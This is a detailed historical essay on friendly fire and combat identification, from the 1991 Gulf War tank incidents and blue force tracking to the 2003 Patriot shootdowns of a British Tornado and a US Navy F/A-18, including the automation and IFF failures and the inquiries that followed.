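Some of the equipment was also misleading. The IFF console displayed a genuine reply from the wrong place and did not warn the operator that the target had moved on. If Cox's account of the track number is correct, the computers also reused a number that people in the room still associated with the airliner. In *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air defence systems, Bode and Watts (2021) argue that "human error" is too simple an explanation for such cases because it draws attention away from the automated features and the nearly impossible tasks they leave to operators. This applies well to the IFF console, but less well to the officer who had the correct height in front of him and did not look at it.

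The evidence is stronger for displaying the computers' measurements so that decision-makers can read them at a glance than for the larger change of automating their decisions. Clearer displays also have limits. Another Aegis cruiser, USS *Gettysburg*, shot down an American fighter in 2024. In 1994, the replies that could have saved the Black Hawks were on the AWACS screens for several minutes, in front of controllers who did not think helicopters were their concern.

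## Identifying vehicles and soldiers, from the 1991 Gulf War to blue force tracking

The Black Hawks and the *Vincennes* carried IFF sets, but American tanks in the 1991 Gulf War had none. The tanks also had no compasses, because a magnetic compass does not work inside 60 tons of steel. Crews navigated with satellite receivers, some of which were ordinary commercial models.

In August 1991 the Pentagon announced that friendly fire had killed 35 of the 148 Americans who died in battle, or 24 percent, and had injured 72 of the 467 who were wounded and survived (Deseret News, *Friendly fire killed 35 of 148 Americans in Gulf*).

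| Type of incident | Incidents | Killed | Wounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground fire at ground targets | 16 | 24 | 57 |
| Air attack on ground targets | 9 | 11 | 15 |
| Ship to ship, or ground fire at aircraft | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 28 | 35 | 72 |

These figures leave out allies. American A-10 ground-attack aircraft also killed nine British soldiers when their missiles hit two armoured carriers.

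The Pentagon had earlier estimated 11 deaths in six incidents. According to the Los Angeles Times' *'Friendly Fire' Toll in Gulf Is Raised to 35 Americans*, the toll tripled after investigators looked for the chemical traces that American munitions leave. Only American tanks fired shells of depleted uranium, a dense metal that leaves traces on whatever it hits, so a quick test could show who had destroyed a vehicle. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Friendly-fire Incidents* counts 21 American tanks and infantry fighting vehicles contaminated by these shells. Hostile fire destroyed or disabled fewer than ten American combat vehicles.

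Some of the 35 deaths did not result from mistaken identification. Seven of the 11 men killed from the air died when a missile malfunctioned in flight and hit their vehicle, and another man died when an artillery shell burst early.

### Hitting what they could not identify

The usual technical explanation for the ground incidents is that thermal sights let tank gunners detect and hit vehicles so far away that they looked like warm blobs and were hard to identify. These sights form an image from heat, so they work in darkness and through some dust and smoke. American sights were much better than Iraqi ones, and American crews often destroyed tanks whose crews had not seen them.

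Visibility mattered as well as distance. The Center for Army Lessons Learned's *Introduction and Historical Perspective*, an Army review of the war, attributes 12 of the Army's 15 incidents to vehicles firing directly at other vehicles. Up to ten of the 12 took place within 1,500 metres, well inside the range of a tank gun. But all except one happened at night, and nearly all in dust, smoke, rain or fog. These conditions reduced the distance at which a gunner could identify a vehicle much more than the distance at which he could hit it. A sight that identified tanks at three kilometres on a clear day might have prevented few of these incidents.

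Because gunners could not tell what they were looking at, they judged targets by location. This depended on knowing the positions of the forces around them, which soldiers call situational awareness. When that knowledge was wrong, gunners usually misidentified the target. The Office of Technology Assessment recounts a case in which two American units were moving in parallel at night on either side of a gentle rise. Iraqi infantry between them fired rocket-propelled grenades at one unit's infantry vehicles. Tank crews in the other unit mistook the explosions for the muzzle flashes of Iraqi tanks, fired back, and hit the first unit.

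Another group of tanks had just destroyed two Iraqi tanks crossing in front of it when two more vehicles appeared, heading the same way. The group had received radio confirmation that all friendly vehicles were behind it. But one gunner noticed that the wheels glowed hot in his sight, as those of American infantry vehicles do, and called out to hold fire. The vehicles carried friendly scouts who had reported driving north when they were driving west.

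Sometimes the shooters were lost. According to GAO's *Investigation of a U.S. Army Fratricide Incident*, leaders of a cavalry squadron had not worked out their position and crossed a boundary beyond which they knew there might be friendly troops. Their soldiers fired on American engineers waiting beside a supply route for a recovery vehicle, killing one and wounding another.

Training exercises suggest that better position reports could prevent much friendly fire. At the Army's National Training Center in California, where lasers simulate gunfire and computers record the hits, the RAND Corporation studied 83 mock battles and found 18 cases of direct friendly fire. In half of them, the shooter needed only to know where the neighbouring unit was, and in another third, the position of a single isolated vehicle. In the remaining sixth, friend and enemy were so close together that only an identification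 device would have been certain to help.

### Tape, lights and heated metal

The first remedies were markings. Coalition crews marked their vehicles with an inverted V in tape or paint that showed up in infrared viewers. Some troops carried the Budd Light, a small blinking infrared lamp that soldiers could assemble from parts sold in electronics shops. After the war the Army bought 20,000 of the lamps and 120,000 square feet of the tape.

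Anyone with night-vision goggles could see these lamps, and by the early 1990s mail-order firms sold such goggles for about a thousand dollars. This mattered little in 1991, because few Iraqis had them. A worse problem for tank crews was that the thermal sights used to aim American guns could not detect the lamps. The lamps emitted near-infrared light, which night-vision goggles amplify, but thermal sights worked at much longer wavelengths. A gunner could therefore aim at a friendly vehicle without seeing its working lamp.

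Army engineers then built a beacon visible through thermal sights. It was a bent metal sheet, heated on one side, that a motor turned on a short mast so that the vehicle seemed to blink hot and cold. The tank's own exhaust could hide the beacon from some angles. The Army planned to make 300, enough for one armoured brigade.

A marking of any kind depends on the observer recognising it, so it works only as well as his eyesight and training allow.

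### The battlefield transponder and why the Army cancelled it

The more ambitious remedy was to give vehicles an electronic friend-or-foe system like those aircraft had carried for half a century. The Army chose a design after testing competing systems at Fort Bliss, Texas, and named it the Battlefield Combat Identification System (BCIS). A gunner's set sent an encrypted signal where the gun was pointing, in a narrow millimetre-wave radio beam, which passes through dust and smoke better than a laser does. A friendly vehicle in the beam sent a reply. The exchange had to be very fast because the side that shoots first in a tank fight has a large advantage. Crews train to fire within ten seconds of detecting a target, and good crews do it in six, so even a one-second check is a serious delay.

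The programme could not supply enough sets for everyone at an acceptable cost, a problem that had also helped to end Mark XV. The GAO's *Combat Identification Systems* (1995) estimated that Army and Navy systems of this kind could cost more than $4 billion. By 2001 the Army wanted 16,414 sets. The Pentagon Inspector General's audit, *Acquisition of the Battlefield Combat Identification System*, put their cost over the programme's life at $918.5 million, about $56,000 each. The Army had planned money for only 1,169 sets, 7 percent of the requirement, to go to one division.

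The GAO's *Combat Identification Systems* (2001) reports that the Marine Corps declined an agreement with the Army on battlefield identification because it wanted to concentrate on attacks from the air and the Army's set was hard to fit to fixed-wing aircraft. In December 2001 the Army ended 17 programmes, including BCIS, to pay for a planned lighter force, according to *Procurement* (2001) on the military news site StrategyPage. The Army's next budget, *Army RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2002), included no development money for the vehicle system after 2001, when the total had reached about $124 million. In 2002 the Army also cancelled a laser version for individual soldiers and moved the technology into another project. Its 2003 budget says this was done to fund "other high priority programs".

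Position reports had more uses than identification devices, which is a better argument for choosing them than RAND's figures. An identification device only helps prevent friendly fire, while a map of one's own forces also helps commanders move, supply and coordinate them. By 2000 the Army ranked its position-sharing system among the top priorities of its digital programme, according to GAO. RAND's figures seem to justify the choice, since better knowledge of positions would have prevented 15 of the 18 cases and only three required a device. But a working transponder on every vehicle could have stopped all 18.

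### How a position reaches another screen

Blue force tracking, named for the color of friendly forces on American maps, is a networked display of the positions that friendly units report for themselves. The Army adapted its existing command system for vehicles to work by satellite. It sent this version to Afghanistan and then, in the year before the invasion of Iraq, to the units that would take part in the invasion.

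1. A satellite-navigation receiver on the vehicle calculates the vehicle's position.
2. A computer adds the unit's identity and the time and sends the report by radio to a communications satellite.
3. The satellite relays it to a ground station, which combines it with reports from other units.
4. The station sends the combined picture back through the satellite.
5. A computer in another vehicle draws a blue symbol on its map at the reported position.

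A second design passes the report from vehicle to vehicle by ground radio, so two tanks separated by a ridge can still exchange positions through a third. This avoids sending reports through a distant station but requires enough equipped vehicles within radio range.

In both designs, the symbol marks where the vehicle was when it last reported, so the error is the vehicle's speed multiplied by the time since that report. A vehicle driving at 40 kilometres an hour and reporting every five minutes is 3.3 kilometres from its symbol just before the next report. If the network needs another minute to process and deliver each report, the gap grows to 4 kilometres. Engineers can narrow it by making the set report after a certain distance as well as a certain time. With a report every 800 metres and the same one-minute delay, the worst case is about 1.5 kilometres, still as far as most of the 1991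 gunners were from the vehicles they hit.

A parked vehicle has no such error, and a kilometre may not matter to a commander planning the next hour, but it matters a great deal to a gunner. The British Parliament's Public Accounts Committee concluded in its *Twenty-First Report* of 2007 that the "inevitable time-lag" in such systems would limit their use for positive target identification.

Coverage is the other limit. If only a company commander's vehicle carries a set, one symbol stands for a dozen or more vehicles that may be spread over a wide area. Soldiers on foot may have no set at all, and a set can fail or lose its satellite link. Allies may have different equipment or none. A study of the 2003 campaign by the Pentagon's Office of Force Transformation, with the British Ministry of Defence, found that the trackers contributed significantly to combat effectiveness, but that American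 and British units differed in how well they could use them and needed more time to train. The British government told Parliament in 2004 that it had kept the American equipment in Iraq after the invasion because of its experience in the campaign (Hansard 2004). The American network later grew to more than 98,000 vehicles, aircraft and other platforms, according to the U.S. Army's *Army set to modernize Blue Force Tracking network*.

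### A receiver near Kandahar and orange panels near Basra

On 5 December 2001, American Special Forces soldiers and Afghan troops under Hamid Karzai, the country's future president, were fighting Taliban across a river north of Kandahar. The Americans called for an air strike, and a B-52 dropped a 2,000-pound bomb that steers by satellite navigation to the coordinates it is given. It exploded about 100 metres from the Americans and their allies. According to that day's Pentagon briefing, summarised in *Defense Department Report, December 5*, it killed three Americans and five Afghans and injured 19 Americans.

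Defence officials later concluded that an Air Force controller on the ground had sent the bomber his own position, the Los Angeles Times reported in *The U.S. Bomb That Nearly Killed Karzai*. He had worked out the enemy's coordinates on a satellite-navigation receiver and then changed its batteries. When it came back on, it automatically displayed its own location, and he did not re-enter the enemy's coordinates.

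The receiver was accurate, but the controller misread what its numbers referred to, much as the supervisor on the *Vincennes* read a genuine reply from the wrong place. On such a display, the user's own position and the target both appear as strings of digits, and on a short-range battlefield they may differ only in the last few. If the receiver had come back on with a blank target field, he would have had to start again. The receiver held the information needed to prevent the attack, but no step in the procedure compared the target with the caller's own position.

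In the second case, A-10 aircraft attacked a British armoured column in southern Iraq on 28 March 2003, killing Lance Corporal Matty Hull and wounding four others. The vehicles carried orange panels to show pilots that they were friendly, but the pilots mistook the panels for Iraqi missile launchers. Blue force tracking could have corrected them only if someone had asked a person with a current picture of British positions.

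That became one of the points in dispute. The American inquiry cleared the pilots. The British board of inquiry found that they had not followed procedure because they did not seek clearance from ground controllers before opening fire, Asharq Al-Awsat reported. The Los Angeles Times' *Soldier's death under U.S. fire called criminal* reports that a British coroner ruled in 2007 that the pilots should have flown lower to identify the convoy, that they had not acted in self-defence, and that the attack was unlawful.

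The British board's criticism suggests that consulting a controller was the more reliable safeguard, since a controller might have known where the British were. A lower pass would have given the pilots a better look at the panels, but they had already mistaken the panels for something else, and two low passes had not saved the Black Hawks. The evidence took years to reach the public. The Public Accounts Committee found that the board took 14 months, partly because it waited for the American report, and that publication took another 20 while Britain tried to persuade the United States to declassify it. The committee also noted that the ministry had printed 60,000 reminder cards on combat identification for the campaign, which reached Iraq but were not given to the troops.

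### What a blue symbol can support

A recent blue symbol where a gunner is aiming is a good reason to hold fire and check, but it does not prove that the vehicle in the sight is friendly. The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that position errors could amount to dozens of metres, so the friendly vehicle might be behind a clump of trees while the gunner looks at an enemy. An old symbol can also protect an enemy who has moved into a place that a friendly unit has left. These mistakes do not cause friendly fire, but the crew that holds back misses a shot and is sometimes killed.

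The opposite inference, that whatever has no symbol is hostile, is much weaker. The Office described a fire-control computer that would calculate a target's position from the tank's own position, the range and the direction of the gun, and compare it with the reported positions of friends. If nothing matched, the crew could assume the target was hostile, although the Office suggested further confirmation in case a friend's equipment had failed. In a computer simulation it cited, friendly fire disappeared when every unit knew the exact position of every friend. The inference is sound only under that assumption. If some friends' positions are missing or late, a target without a symbol may still be a friend, as may one that doesn't answer a radio challenge.

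How reliably a missing symbol indicates an enemy depends on the base rate, as with the aircraft sensors. If the screen correctly shows 95 percent of the 200 friendly vehicles in an area, ten are left without a symbol in the right place. With 90 enemy vehicles around, one in ten of the unmarked vehicles is friendly. Once most of the enemy has fled and ten remain, half of the unmarked vehicles are friendly, though the display works as well as before. Civilian vehicles never appear on the display, which makes the inference even less reliable. Psychologists later tested in the laboratory whether soldiers reason this way.

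### Whether friendly fire fell

Official reviews found more progress in equipment than in results. Ten years after the Gulf War, GAO reported that the Pentagon still had no agreed overall design for its identification systems, and warned that friendly fire might well continue. In 2007 the Public Accounts Committee found that identification had improved in some areas, such as air and naval operations, but that over half of Britain's equipment programmes for it had been delayed, deferred or cut back in the previous four years. Four friendly-fire incidents had killed British servicemen in the 2003 invasion, including the A-10 attack and one outside Basra in which a British tank fired on another and killed two men. Rasmussen (2007), a Navy commander, concluded in a thesis for an American staff college that despite considerable effort the services had yet to reduce the likelihood of firing on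 friendly forces and civilians.

Such a conclusion is difficult to test with casualty rates, partly because detection has changed. The 1991 toll tripled when investigators had a chemical test, and earlier wars had nothing comparable. The rates also depend on how friendly fire is defined. The Army's training command counts only deliberate fire at a supposed enemy, which would exclude the seven deaths from the faulty missile and the one from the early shell burst. That would leave 27 deaths, or 18 percent of the total instead of 24.

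The share of deaths caused by friendly fire also depends on how effective the enemy is. In 1991, friendly fire killed 35 Americans and other battle causes killed 113. Had the other causes killed five times as many, friendly fire would have accounted for only 6 percent of the total, even if American gunners had been no more careful. The Center for Army Lessons Learned therefore preferred to divide friendly-fire casualties by all the casualties that American forces inflicted, including an estimated 20,000 Iraqis, a figure it considered conservative. On that basis the rate was well under 1 percent. The Office of Technology Assessment thought this measure suited a war for survival, in which relative losses help decide who wins. For a limited war, where the aim is to lose as few people as possible, it thought friendly fire's share of one's own losses was the better guide.

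The two measures can rank the same forces in opposite orders. In RAND's mock battles at the National Training Center, friendly direct fire accounted for at least 1 percent of the vehicles that visiting units lost, far below the 24 percent of deaths in the Gulf War. The visitors lost many vehicles to a resident opposing force that trained on the same ground all year. But when the Army later counted the visiting units' hits, about 5 percent had struck their own side, several times the Gulf War rate by the same measure.

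## The Patriot shootdowns of March and April 2003

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews were assigned to stop ballistic missiles and had no assigned role against aircraft. They could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's transmissions. They shot down two allied aircraft about ten days apart, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, and killed the three men aboard, because their screens showed each aircraft as a missile. Between the two shootdowns, an American F-16 pilot mistook a Patriot radar for an enemy one and fired on it. Patriots engaged nine Iraqi missiles, with eight certain successes and one probable, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense.

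### From a radar echo to a launch

A Patriot battery has a radar, a truck-mounted control station, and several launchers. Two soldiers sit in the control station. An officer decides whether to fire, and an assistant selects tracks on the screen.

1. The radar detects an object, and the computer starts a track.
2. The computer classifies the track from its speed, height, angle of descent and other features, including whether it answers IFF. A symbol on the screen shows the result, such as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile. For a ballistic missile the computer also estimates where it came from and where it will land.
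3. The operators can challenge the track by IFF and open a table of its flight data to check whether the symbol makes sense.
4. Battalion headquarters, which sees the tracks of several batteries and receives reports from other radars, sends its own picture and its orders over a data link. The Air Force normally decides whether a battery may fire.
5. If a launcher is at "ready" and not on standby, the computer loads the target's data into a missile and launches it.
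6. The missile flies towards the predicted meeting point. The newest type in 2003, the PAC-3, then searches for the target with its own seeker and destroys it by collision. The operators can still abort the missile in flight.

Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) allow about 20 seconds for detection, 10 to 60 seconds for the officer to verify the track and 20 seconds to prepare the missile. The total before launch is 50 to 100 seconds, and only the officer's check can be shortened much.

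Patriot has two firing modes. In semi-automatic mode it will not fire until an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s American system meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates much lower, in air that friendly aircraft also use, and the Army told crews not to use automatic mode when it first fielded the system in 1984. But hitting a ballistic missile takes calculations too complex and too quick for an operator to take part in each one, so crews switched to automatic against Iraqi missiles in 1991. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, mainly objects that the mode is nearly all-or-nothing, with few points at which an operator can influence an engagement once it has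 begun.

Soldiers also call a battery "autonomous" when it operates without a proper connection to its battalion. Such a battery can be in either firing mode.

Before the invasion, Patriot crews in Kuwait were already seeing false missile tracks. In *Blue On Blue*, Riggs (2004) describes what he saw as a Dallas television reporter living with a Patriot battalion. Soldiers in its operations centre were watching the symbol of an incoming ballistic missile when an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, threw open the door and shouted at them not to shoot. The soldiers told Riggs that they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. More often, the false tracks matched nothing in the sky. Raytheon's trainer could not reproduce them for practice. A Patriot battery in Jordan had met the same problem, but according to an internal Army review, nobody had told the units supporting the Marines in Kuwait.

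### Tornado ZG710

On the third night of the campaign, two Royal Air Force Tornado bombers were returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. Ground crew had checked the Mode 4 set of the second aircraft, ZG710, before its engines started, and the navigator confirmed on the way home that the IFF switches were set correctly. At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March, just after the aircraft began its descent, a Patriot missile hit it at 17,938 feet, instantly killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

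The RAF's board of inquiry worked in parallel with American investigators, and its findings appear in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when their system displayed a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They challenged it by IFF, got no reply and fired one missile.

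The Patriot's computer correctly applied its criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles, and the Tornado met them. The criteria covered a very wide range of speeds and descents because the programmers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have. Iraq fired no anti-radiation missiles at coalition ground forces during the war, according to The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004).

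The lack of an IFF reply was one of the criteria for the label, so when the crew challenged the track and again got no reply, they learned almost nothing new, though they probably took it as confirmation.

The board concluded that the Tornado's IFF set most likely failed to reply because its power supply had failed. Some failures of this kind gave the crew no cockpit warning. The board found no firm evidence that ZG710 had answered any challenge during its mission. An RAF missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft neither reported the Tornado nor logged a fault. In the MIT master's thesis *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, McCarthy (2013) suggests that the unit may not have challenged the aircraft, or may have missed the lack of a reply.

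The battery had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted identification mode that all coalition aircraft in Iraq used as well as Mode 4. McCarthy argues that Mode 1 would have provided a double check, but it would not have helped if the Tornado's transponder had lost all power, because the aircraft could not have replied in either mode.

The battery probably lacked the codes because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, which left the crew without a data link to their battalion. The link would normally have supplied the codes and the battalion's wider picture of the sky. With that picture, the crew might also have seen that the track was one of a pair of aircraft on a published approach. The other Tornado's IFF was working, according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site. The crew could reach the battalion only by voice,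 through a neighbouring battery. McCarthy thinks this relay was too slow for them to ask about an apparent missile already on its way to them. Hours or days earlier, though, the battalion could have used it to tell them to narrow the criteria, which they could have typed in by hand.

The board found that the crew had about a minute to decide. The Cove gives three minutes from classification to impact, which presumably includes the time before the crew acted and the Patriot's flight. The Times put the Tornado about 16 miles from the battery, or "one minute's flying time", but that implies 960 miles an hour, far too fast for a bomber coming in to land. A minute fits the missile the crew thought they faced better than it fits the Tornado. The board concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the track as its path changed. But the Army had trained them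 to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and if the track had been a real anti-radiation missile, they would have risked losing their radar by waiting.

The rules of engagement permitted the shot. The Cove reports that the battery's orders allowed it to fire only at targets identified as hostile. A track with the missile symbol met that test. Nobody expected a friendly anti-radiation missile to be flying at a Patriot battery, so classifying the track as an anti-radiation missile also identified it as hostile.

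### The transponder and the longer list

US Central Command, which ran the campaign, published its finding in May 2004. It blamed the misidentification on a failure of the Tornado's transponder and concluded that the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", following their procedures and rules. It found no negligence and disciplined nobody, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The full American report was apparently harsher. *Pentagon accused of cover up over downing of UK plane* (2004), an agency report in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, quotes it as attributing the mistake "in major part" to an incorrect IFF setting.

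The aircrew would be at fault if they had chosen a wrong setting, but not if the power supply had failed. The RAF board considered whether the navigator had switched the IFF set off, by accident or on purpose, and concluded that he had not. It had the aircraft's data recorder, the wreckage and witness statements from both countries, but it inferred the power failure and never claimed to have found the broken part.

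The board named eight contributory factors. Five concerned Patriot: its classification criteria, the rules of engagement, the crew's firing doctrine and training, the battery's isolation, and its missing Mode 1 codes. The other three were the Tornado's IFF fault, an approach route planned without regard to the batteries' locations, and misleading instructions to aircrew about flying without IFF. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame.

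The British and American governments agreed that the immediate cause was the battery mistaking the Tornado for an anti-radiation missile, and that a working transponder would have prevented the shootdown. National interest may have influenced what each account emphasized, since the American one dwells on the British equipment. But the British list of causes also includes failures in the RAF's own aircraft and instructions.

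The longer list of causes is also the better explanation. Military planners already knew that friendly aircraft often failed to answer. An Army briefing on the war's lessons, described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), rated electronic identification as having "low reliability" and noted that earlier exercises in the region had identified too few aircraft. The Defense Science Board reached the same view of Mode 4. If some transponders will inevitably fail to answer, an air defence system needs other ways to avoid firing on friendly aircraft. The battery in Kuwait had no other means of catching the error.

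### An F-16 fires on a Patriot radar

The following day, 24 March, a Patriot radar about 30 miles south of Najaf, Iraq, locked on to an American F-16. The pilot fired an AGM-88 anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar but hurt nobody, Central Command said (Fox News, *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*). The pilot believed the radar belonged to an enemy missile battery, according to the Defense Science Board.

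Government Executive adds that the Patriot crew had left the battery in automatic mode while taking cover, and that the system had wrongly identified the aircraft as hostile. Central Command's announcement mentioned only the lock. If the account is right, nobody was in the control station to notice the error.

The F-16 pilot's evidence was poor too. An enemy battery locks on to an aircraft before it fires, but a friendly battery can lock on by mistake, and the loss of the Tornado had just shown that it might then fire as well. IFF lets a battery question an aircraft but gives the pilot no way to question the battery. Soon afterwards the Navy pilot who would die on 2 April wrote to his mother about "steering clear of the Patriot batteries". The F-16's shot also undermined the assumption behind the Tornado engagement, that an anti-radiation missile flying at a Patriot must be hostile, because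 this one was friendly.

### The F/A-18 near Karbala

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a human decision before each launch. They had the batteries put their launchers on standby but left the computers in automatic mode. The computer could still process an engagement, but no missile would launch until somebody brought a launcher back to ready. With the computers in automatic mode, however, bringing the launchers to ready also meant firing.

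Shortly after midnight on 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying one of two F/A-18C Hornets returning to the aircraft carrier USS *Kitty Hawk* from a bombing raid. The jets passed near Karbala, where ground forces were moving through a narrow gap toward Baghdad. Intelligence officers had told the Patriot battalion to expect missiles with chemical warheads there.

One battery reported an incoming ballistic missile to the battalion's command centre, which accepted the report. Seconds later a second battery, nearer the front, also reported a missile and concluded that it was heading for the battery and the troops it was defending. According to Central Command's summary of its investigation, quoted in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), the agreement between the two reports made everyone "increasingly confident" that the threat was real. Riggs's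 unnamed Army sources say that the second battery's screen showed a launch point in Iraq and an impact point on the battery's own position, and that the symbol did not resemble any false track the crew had seen before.

The two batteries' reports were weaker evidence than they seemed, because both batteries used the same kind of radar and the same software and covered the same airspace. Anything that misled one could also mislead the other, and the command centre had no conflicting data from a different type of sensor.

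The tactical director, the officer in charge at the command centre, then gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready". According to Hawley, he meant only to prepare them. But the batteries under him were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and he either did not know this or forgot it in the rush. As soon as a launcher was ready, the system fired. In semi-automatic mode, the same order would have readied the launchers without firing.

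Two missiles launched at the target. The operators could have opened the table of flight data showing whether the object was flying at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but Riggs's sources say the launch came first. The crew saw the target vanish from the screen and celebrated. One of the missiles had struck White's aircraft and killed him.

About 100 miles to the south, according to the same sources, another battery nearly fired at the second Hornet after its symbol suddenly changed from an unknown target to a ballistic missile. The officers there had an order to launch, but they were farther to the rear and had more time, so they held fire while they examined the flight data. This is the best evidence in the case that the displays held enough information to expose the error, but it comes from anonymous sources, and Riggs reports that none of the battalion's data recorders was working.

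Central Command published its summary in December 2004, more than 20 months after White's death, and announced no disciplinary action. It found that operators at two batteries and the command centre had mistaken the aircraft for an Iraqi missile. Soldiers had also broken standard launch procedures, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, though the summary gave no details. An Army board had recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he did not abort the missiles in flight. Hawley thought this unfair and believed the board was confident that the director should have known only because it had the benefit of hindsight.

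### A misidentified aircraft or a false track

Hawley's account of the shootdown differs from the official one in more than emphasis.

| Question | Central Command's summary | Hawley, *Patriot Wars* |
|---|---|---|
| What did the operators see? | White's aircraft, which they took for a missile | A false track caused by radar interference, with no missile behind it |
| What did the command centre order? | The launch of two missiles | Launchers to ready, which in automatic mode meant a launch |
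| Why did the missiles hit the aircraft? | It was the object they were tracking | The interceptor's seeker looked for a missile, found none and found the aircraft |

If Central Command is right, the radar was tracking a real object and the software misclassified it. If Hawley is right, the classification fitted the data but the data were false, so tighter classification criteria might not have helped. White would then have died because he was flying near a point where the computer had predicted a missile would be. The seeker does not check an object's identity when it arrives, so it can home in on an aircraft that is close enough to the predicted meeting point.

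The F/A-18's speed favours Hawley's account. The Washington Post noted that Central Command had not explained how operators could mistake an aircraft for something much faster, whereas a false track needn't move like an aircraft. Hawley had also read the inquiry documents and interviewed people who knew the case. But he had earlier written, in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), that the F/A-18 "was misclassified as a tactical ballistic missile", which is close to the official version. He may have used "misclassified" loosely or later changed his mind.

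Riggs's sources do not settle it. They say the command centre's screen showed a ballistic missile and, separately, an unknown target. If the unknown target was White, the missile was a false track. But the unknown target could also have been the other Hornet, whose symbol was still "unknown" at the time, and the later change in that symbol sounds like an aircraft being relabelled.

The screens showed an Iraqi missile where there was none, and the Patriots fired after an order from the command centre and destroyed White's aircraft. Hawley and Riggs's sources agree that the order was to ready the launchers, and Central Command's version could describe the effect of that order. It is unclear whether the track followed the aircraft or a phantom near it.

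Theodore Postol, an MIT professor who had disputed the Army's claims for Patriot in 1991, proposed a mechanism that could make both descriptions partly true. He presented it as a hypothesis in 2004, in *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*. A radar measures range by timing its echoes. Suppose two Patriot radars in the same operating mode illuminate one aircraft. The first radar receives its own echo, then a pulse from the second radar that has also bounced off the aircraft. It treats the later pulse as another echo of its own and places a second, false target farther away along the same line.

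In Postol's example, the late pulse arrives 0.1 milliseconds after the true echo. Radio waves travel 30 kilometres in that time, and a radar halves the distance to allow for the return trip, so the false target appears 15 kilometres beyond the aircraft. If the aircraft is 15 kilometres from the radar, the false target appears twice as far away and twice as high, and when the aircraft moves across the line of sight, the false target seems to move twice as fast. Postol calculated that, for certain heights and radar spacings, the false target's height, speed and rate of descent would closely match those of an Iraqi short-range missile.

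The idea fits Hawley's later statement that interference caused the track, and Riggs's report that soldiers first saw such ghost tracks when they operated in Kuwait, where there were many batteries. It would also explain why a false missile appeared near a real aircraft. Its weakness is that Postol had to estimate where the batteries were.

He also applied this explanation to the Tornado, where it is less convincing. Using data from an appendix to the American report, he argued that the battery had fired at a ghost heading for a troop camp 15 kilometres to the north, that the computer had ranked the ghost too low a threat to mark for engagement, and that the interceptor had then found the Tornado. The RAF board found instead that the aircraft's own flight profile met the criteria for a missile as it began to descend. The board could compare the battery's account with the Tornado's recorder.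 The equivalent radar data for White's aircraft do not exist, if Riggs is right about the battalion's recorders.

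## What the Patriot investigations found and what changed, 2004 to 2017

The crews near Karbala had few means of catching their error, whether they fired at a mislabelled aircraft or at a false track, and the crew that shot down the Tornado had even fewer. Two reviews tried to explain why. A task force of the Defense Science Board worked from August 2003 to June 2004 and published a short summary of its secret report in January 2005. A team from the Army Research Laboratory that included Hawley began its review in 2004 at the request of Major General Michael Vane, the head of the Army's air defence branch. Vane had asked by email how to make people vigilant at the right moment when their work was "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

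### Mode 4, shared information and automatic operation

The Defense Science Board judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success because no attacking missile harmed coalition forces. It traced the friendly-fire incidents to shortfalls in Mode 4, in information sharing between air defence systems, and in how crews operated Patriot, but warned that the data were often too thin to establish exact causes.

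Mode 4 had performed very poorly, as it had in many earlier exercises, and the panel was puzzled that the problem had never received enough support for a lasting fix. The panel wanted it fixed, and also wanted protection that does not depend on a radio reply, such as safe corridors for returning aircraft. A corridor helps only if the battery knows where it is. The Tornado was flying a published approach, but the Patriot crew had no data link through which to learn this.

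Officers tended to assume that Patriot batteries, AWACS radar aircraft and Aegis ships routinely exchanged data and matched their tracks. The panel found that the military lacked the communication links, the means of correlating tracks from different sensors, and an overall design for sharing data. A Patriot battery could be "very much alone", with its battalion headquarters as its closest contact, and sometimes that link was weak too. In the F/A-18 shootdown, a track from an AWACS or a ship might have contradicted the two batteries' reports of a missile.

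Crews ran Patriot largely automatically and had learned to trust its software. The panel thought heavy missile attacks would require such a design, but it was poorly suited to Iraq, where coalition aircraft flew more than 4,000 sorties, or individual flights, for every enemy missile. The remedy was to give operators more control over the system's major actions, with new software, displays and training to support this. In a passage Hawley quotes from the full report, the panel also asked for training on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises".

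Giving operators more control helps only if they have enough information to judge a track. The crew that fired at the Tornado already had control, since they challenged the track by IFF and then chose to shoot. They lacked a working link, a second sensor and any reason to doubt the symbol. The panel's third remedy, more operator control, would have done little for them without the other two.

### How a rare error became 18 percent of engagements

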